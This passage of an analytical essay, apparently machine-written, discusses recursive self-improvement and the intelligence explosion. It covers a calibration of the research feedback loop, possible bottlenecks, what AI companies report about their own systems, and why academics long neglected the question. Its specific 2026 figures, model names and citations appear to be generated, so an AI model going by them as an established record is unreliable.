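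They have almost no evidence for the third number, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to be just strong enough. Each additional index point would have to increase research effort by 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so a 1 percent improvement eventually brings a further 0.56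 percent, then another 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. A loop of this strength amplifies progress from other sources but can't keep it accelerating.

This calculation is rough, and each part of it could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and these estimates give very different thresholds with everything else held fixed.

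| Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, from February 2026, would put the threshold below 9 percent and reverse the conclusion. But combining a recent estimate of efficiency with an older one of research effort may be a mistake. If effort had also started to grow tenfold a year, the return to research would be 1 again and the threshold would be 15 percent.

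The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and in a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also requires computing power for experiments, and making engineers more productive doesn't supply more of it. By one older estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per index point.

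But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have brought a 19 percent gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It names the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

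The method does avoid one problem that the argument has had since Good. The Epoch index has no natural unit. Each doubling of efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points, but would raise an exponential version of it about 90-fold. The choice of scale doesn't affect the product, because the loop starts and ends with efficiency, which has a unit. If we counted every index point as two, a rise in efficiency would add twice as many points, and each point would bring half as much extra research. We can therefore use the method to work out whether efficiency would accelerate, but we would still have to choose a scale to say whether capabilities would.

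Forecasters who considered a similar question in August 2025 thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. METR asked them for the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor alone and still take as long as people do.

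### Where the loop could stall

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe how bottlenecks could limit progress to temporary "growth spurts". AI might improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, and the spurt would end once the others made up most of the training cost. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

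Computing for experiments may be the most important bottleneck. By one estimate, 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows from a hundred to a thousand but they have no more computers to share, most of them may be left waiting for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but their results were inconclusive.

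A loop could also keep accelerating without producing anything like general intelligence. AI systems might become extremely good at optimizing algorithms, where a program can check the results, and improve much more slowly at tasks where success is hard to verify. Efficiency would then accelerate while the abilities that matter most to the economy did not. But narrow progress could also lead to a broader breakthrough, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

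The METR note doesn't treat the evidence for any of these obstacles as overwhelming. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computing, and including it would make an acceleration easier to sustain. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck can slow the process, but he doesn't show that companies couldn't buy or engineer their way around it.

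### What the laboratories report

AI companies have recently begun to publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to research. According to Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote all the code until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. Chen and colleagues cite the essay's claim that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted, while people still mostly chose which problems to work on. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figure that the lines of code each engineer contributed per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite its comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

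All of these figures bear on how research effort responds to better models, but none of them measures that response. An engineer who produces eight times as much code has not necessarily done eight times as much research. The comparison of decisions comes closer to the bottleneck that Chen and colleagues describe, though choosing well between given options is easier than finding a problem worth working on. To find out whether the extra code speeds up progress, we would need to know how fast algorithms have improved since engineers began producing it. Estimates for this period are uncertain because there is little public data on how much computing power was used to train recent models.

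When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep increase from late July came when employees got access to a new model.

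Spending is useful evidence of how much an input adds to research. By a standard result in economics, if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, a 1 percent increase in an input that makes up 10 percent of the budget will raise output by about 0.1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with a 2023 estimate implying that a model one index point better is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old one. Even at 30 percent, AI labour would have to make up about half of the research budget for the loop to reach the threshold of 15 percent per point.

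They found no published figure for the share itself. A 100-fold rise could have taken it from 0.01 to 1 percent, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5 to 50 percent, which would bring OpenAI close to the threshold. The 2023 estimate is also out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

METR has measured the returns to research more directly in one small area, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. Interviews with two of the most active contestants and estimates by an AI model both suggested that each 1 percent gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR calls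 the figure very uncertain, and because it is an average over the whole contest, it doesn't show how quickly the gains became more expensive.

METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 improving it. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. At the average cost of human improvements, $10,000 would pay for a gain of about 4 percent, but the easiest improvements had already been made, so people would probably have achieved less than that too.

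## Why did so few academics take it up?

Good published his argument in 1965, but most of the equations and theorems about it are less than fifteen years old, and at least seven of the works containing them date from 2026. Perhaps the subject is hard to formalize, or perhaps few people with the right training tried. We would expect capable people to have tried and got stuck, probably at the same point, if the subject is hard, and the first people who tried to have found results quickly with simple methods if it was only neglected.

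### A discussion outside the universities

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that one might have expected the intelligence explosion to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but it had not. Good was an eminent academic, yet his article was "largely unappreciated at the time". Later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute, later MIRI. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off. Good's presentation can't have helped, since he gave the argument three sentences in a long chapter about memory and meaning, and offered no theorem to extend or refute.

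Chalmers, the philosopher who brought the idea into an academic journal, had met much of it elsewhere. As a graduate student in the early 1990s, he felt he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, but he later decided he had probably absorbed it from others, such as Moravec in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He returned to the subject when he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and he published his article a year later.

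Chalmers names four academics who had discussed the idea: Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and Hofstadter. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, organized symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Hanson and Moravec wrote equations, although these described economic growth and computing speed rather than intelligence. Two out of four is a high proportion, which suggests that more interest would have produced more mathematics.

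### Twenty-six replies

The symposium on Chalmers's article was the first large test of how academics would respond to the argument. Awret recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on the plan at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had spoken on the singularity. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then invited comments from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, biologists and others. These comments and some unsolicited submissions filled two issues.

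The result was 26 articles by 28 authors, including nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. Chalmers counted about four articles as wholeheartedly in favour of the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. That leaves one article, on consciousness, which he did not classify. Sorting the authors by his classification of their articles gives this picture:

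| Authors | In favour | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Sceptical | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (8) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Philosophers (9) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Others (11) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The four firm supporters were three AI researchers (Hutter, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber) and a physicist. The only philosopher who took a firm position was opposed.

Only about twelve of the 26 articles dealt mainly with whether there would be a singularity, or AI at all. The rest were about topics such as consciousness, personal identity, the consequences of a singularity, or its connections with science fiction and theology. Chalmers found that only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. None of the articles focused on the proportionality thesis, the assumption he considered most crucial.

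The journal reached people with the right training. Hutter had helped devise a formal measure of intelligence, Schmidhuber had a theorem about programs that rewrite themselves, and Hanson had built models of economic growth. But Schmidhuber argued that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there. McDermott and Dennett thought other dangers deserved more attention, such as environmental catastrophe or our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there were even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, and thousands of others could still think about the internet.

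The scarcity of academic work on the intelligence explosion seems to reflect a lack of interest more than failed attempts. Chalmers's article appeared in a journal of consciousness studies, an unlikely place to find a theory of growth, and two of its three parts were about other topics. Chalmers also regarded the questions behind the thesis as very difficult and had no conclusive argument of his own.

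Critics elsewhere also tended to overlook the assumptions about growth. In the 2022 version of his paper, Thorstad observed that they usually either questioned the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines would soon reach the human level. He set out to challenge those assumptions about growth instead, ten years after Chalmers had complained that nobody discussed them.

### The panel at Asilomar

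AI researchers had already given a collective opinion. In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future and address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about it. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report contains no argument against an explosion.

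The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but some members also wanted more research to define the term better and to distinguish kinds of accelerating intelligence. The chairs expected such technical work to improve understanding of how likely an explosion was. This recommendation supports the neglect explanation, because people who knew the field well considered the formal work feasible and worth doing. Judging from the symposium three years later, few academics took up this work.

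Horvitz and Selman also suggest that AI researchers neglected the subject because they had no urgent need to address it. Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 because they had recently learned to modify genes and needed to decide quickly what to do about it. AI researchers in 2009 called the pace of progress in their field somewhat disappointing, and they had no working improvement loop to study or data to fit an equation to.

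### What AI researchers believe

By 2016, the panel's scepticism was no longer typical, at least among researchers who answered surveys. The research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys since then. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later published the results in an academic journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

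One group of 299 respondents read a short version of the explosion argument. It claims that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

| Rating | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
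| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

AI Impacts asked other respondents to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The median estimates that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

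These answers are very similar to those of 2016. According to Thorstad, the median chance of superintelligence within two years was also 10 percent then, and over half of the respondents gave the argument more than a 40 percent chance. In 2023, 53 percent did. Over the same period, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers changed their views about when such machines would arrive much more than their views about what would happen next, perhaps because they had seen a lot of new evidence about AI's abilities and very little about the improvement loop.

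The surveys make it unlikely that academics ignored the argument because they all thought it was absurd. However, respondents were judging a weaker claim than Good's, one about the speed of technological progress. Assessing that claim doesn't require a scale of intelligence, and it assumes that AI is already doing the research.

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date had moved earlier again, to 2042, but gives no new figure for the explosion argument. It adds that the 1,580 respondents probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

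Academics seem to be more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found this difference when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it would naturally follow from automating AI research, and the two who disliked the term were a postdoctoral fellow and a PhD student. Company researchers may know more, since they see unpublished systems, or they may have joined these companies because they already expected dramatic progress. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

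Other recent polls are smaller or cruder. The August 2025 forecasts of faster growth in effective compute came from a pilot study of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (METR 2025). In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 percent answered that it already was, 21 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent expected it in three to 25 years, and 3 percent said never. Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as recursive self-improvement. The poll's definition covers a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human involvement, and people can reasonably disagree about how much help is enough.

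### Where the formal work appeared

Several separate groups did the formal work. MIRI published Yudkowsky's study of returns and the work on Vingean reflection as its own technical reports. Fallenstein and Soares presented their 2014 paper at a specialist conference on artificial general intelligence. The growth equations came from economists, who had developed them to explain something else. The table lists some of the main attempts and the quantity that improves in each.

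| Year | Work | Field it draws on | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Solomonoff | AI research | Computing power per dollar |
| 2003 | Schmidhuber | AI research, logic | Expected reward |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Philosophy | Any capacity G that amplifies itself |
| 2014 | Fallenstein and Soares | Logic | Expected utility, compared with a fallback |
| 2018 | Wang | Computer science | Expected steps to a target program |
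| 2025 | Eth and Davidson | Growth economics | Efficiency of AI software |
| 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth economics | Efficiency of AI algorithms |
| 2026 | Moser and colleagues | Computability theory | A program's score |
| 2026 | Lu | Computability theory | The class of tasks an agent can perform |

These groups did read some of each other's work. Fallenstein and Soares analysed Schmidhuber's machine in detail, and Ord pointed out that recent economic models repeat a step Solomonoff had taken for hardware in 1985. Thorstad, a philosopher, takes his evidence on research productivity from growth economists and notes that the growth models in many arguments for a singularity already include diminishing research productivity. Field and colleagues cite Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Davidson's models.

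But academics can cite a work without building on it. Thorstad's introduction mentions Yudkowsky's 2013 work only as an example of research at institutes. Chen and colleagues open their survey with Good and Schmidhuber, whose ideas they call a "theoretical endpoint" formulated decades before any system could plausibly attempt it.

The most damaging gap was between philosophy and economics. The numbers λ and β in Jones's 1995 equation bear on almost the same question as the proportionality thesis, but Chalmers defended his thesis fifteen years later without using the equation. He could have used two numbers that economists can estimate instead of comparing Turing with an average person, though he would still have needed a way to measure intelligence.

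The groups also had less reason to cooperate than their shared subject suggests, because fully answering one group's question would not answer the other's. Logicians were asking whether a program can trust its successor, and economists were asking whether research effort grows fast enough.

### When the laboratories took it up

Interest rose sharply once AI companies began to pursue self-improvement. In the main part of their search, Chen and colleagues found fewer than ten papers a quarter on self-improving AI in early 2024 and about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Field and colleagues say self-improvement has gone from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. They cite a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at a leading machine learning conference and the plan of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to build automated researchers.

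A shortage of people does not seem to have been the only problem, because theory did not grow along with the rest of the field. Chen and colleagues classified only 60 of their 1,250 papers, fewer than 5 percent, as theory, limits and safety. They consider the most neglected part of the field to be measuring self-improvement well enough to guide governance. The exact share depends on their search terms, and the collection is a sample, but most of the new researchers evidently chose to build systems that improve their scores on a test, which does not require a general theory.

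The companies' involvement has also made some of the evidence harder to obtain. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can observe self-improvement inside the leading laboratories only through what the laboratories publish. An academic who wanted to test a growth equation in 2009 had no improvement loop to measure, and although one may exist now, a few companies hold the best data on it.

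### Hard or neglected?

The simplicity of many recent results is good evidence that academics neglected the subject. Ord's theorem about generation times uses only basic facts about infinite sums, which Good could have applied in 1965. Moser and colleagues based their results on theorems of Kleene and Rice that are more than seventy years old. Yudkowsky guessed that a proper study of returns would take a PhD thesis or a funded team, which is a small project by academic standards.

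But these results are simple partly because they leave out intelligence. Well-qualified people have tried to measure intelligence itself and got stuck. Legg and Hutter's measure still has no agreed reference machine, and over a century of intelligence testing has not given psychologists a scale with meaningful ratios. We would expect this if measuring intelligence is the hard part of the subject. The table of formal work also fits this explanation, since every entry measures something other than intelligence, except Chalmers's, which leaves the quantity unspecified.

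Neglect therefore seems the better explanation for why the results about growth and proof came so late, and difficulty the better one for why nobody has a suitable measure of intelligence. I wouldn't put too much weight on the second explanation. In the 1930s, many economists believed that people's preferences could only be ranked. In the 1940s, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned such a ranking into a cardinal measure by using choices between gambles, which the ranking had left out. If you are indifferent between a pear and a 70 percent chance of an apple (with nothing otherwise), the pear is 70 percent of the way from nothing to the apple on your scale. Only a handful of people have looked for something comparable for machine intelligence, so their failure is weak evidence that it can't be found.
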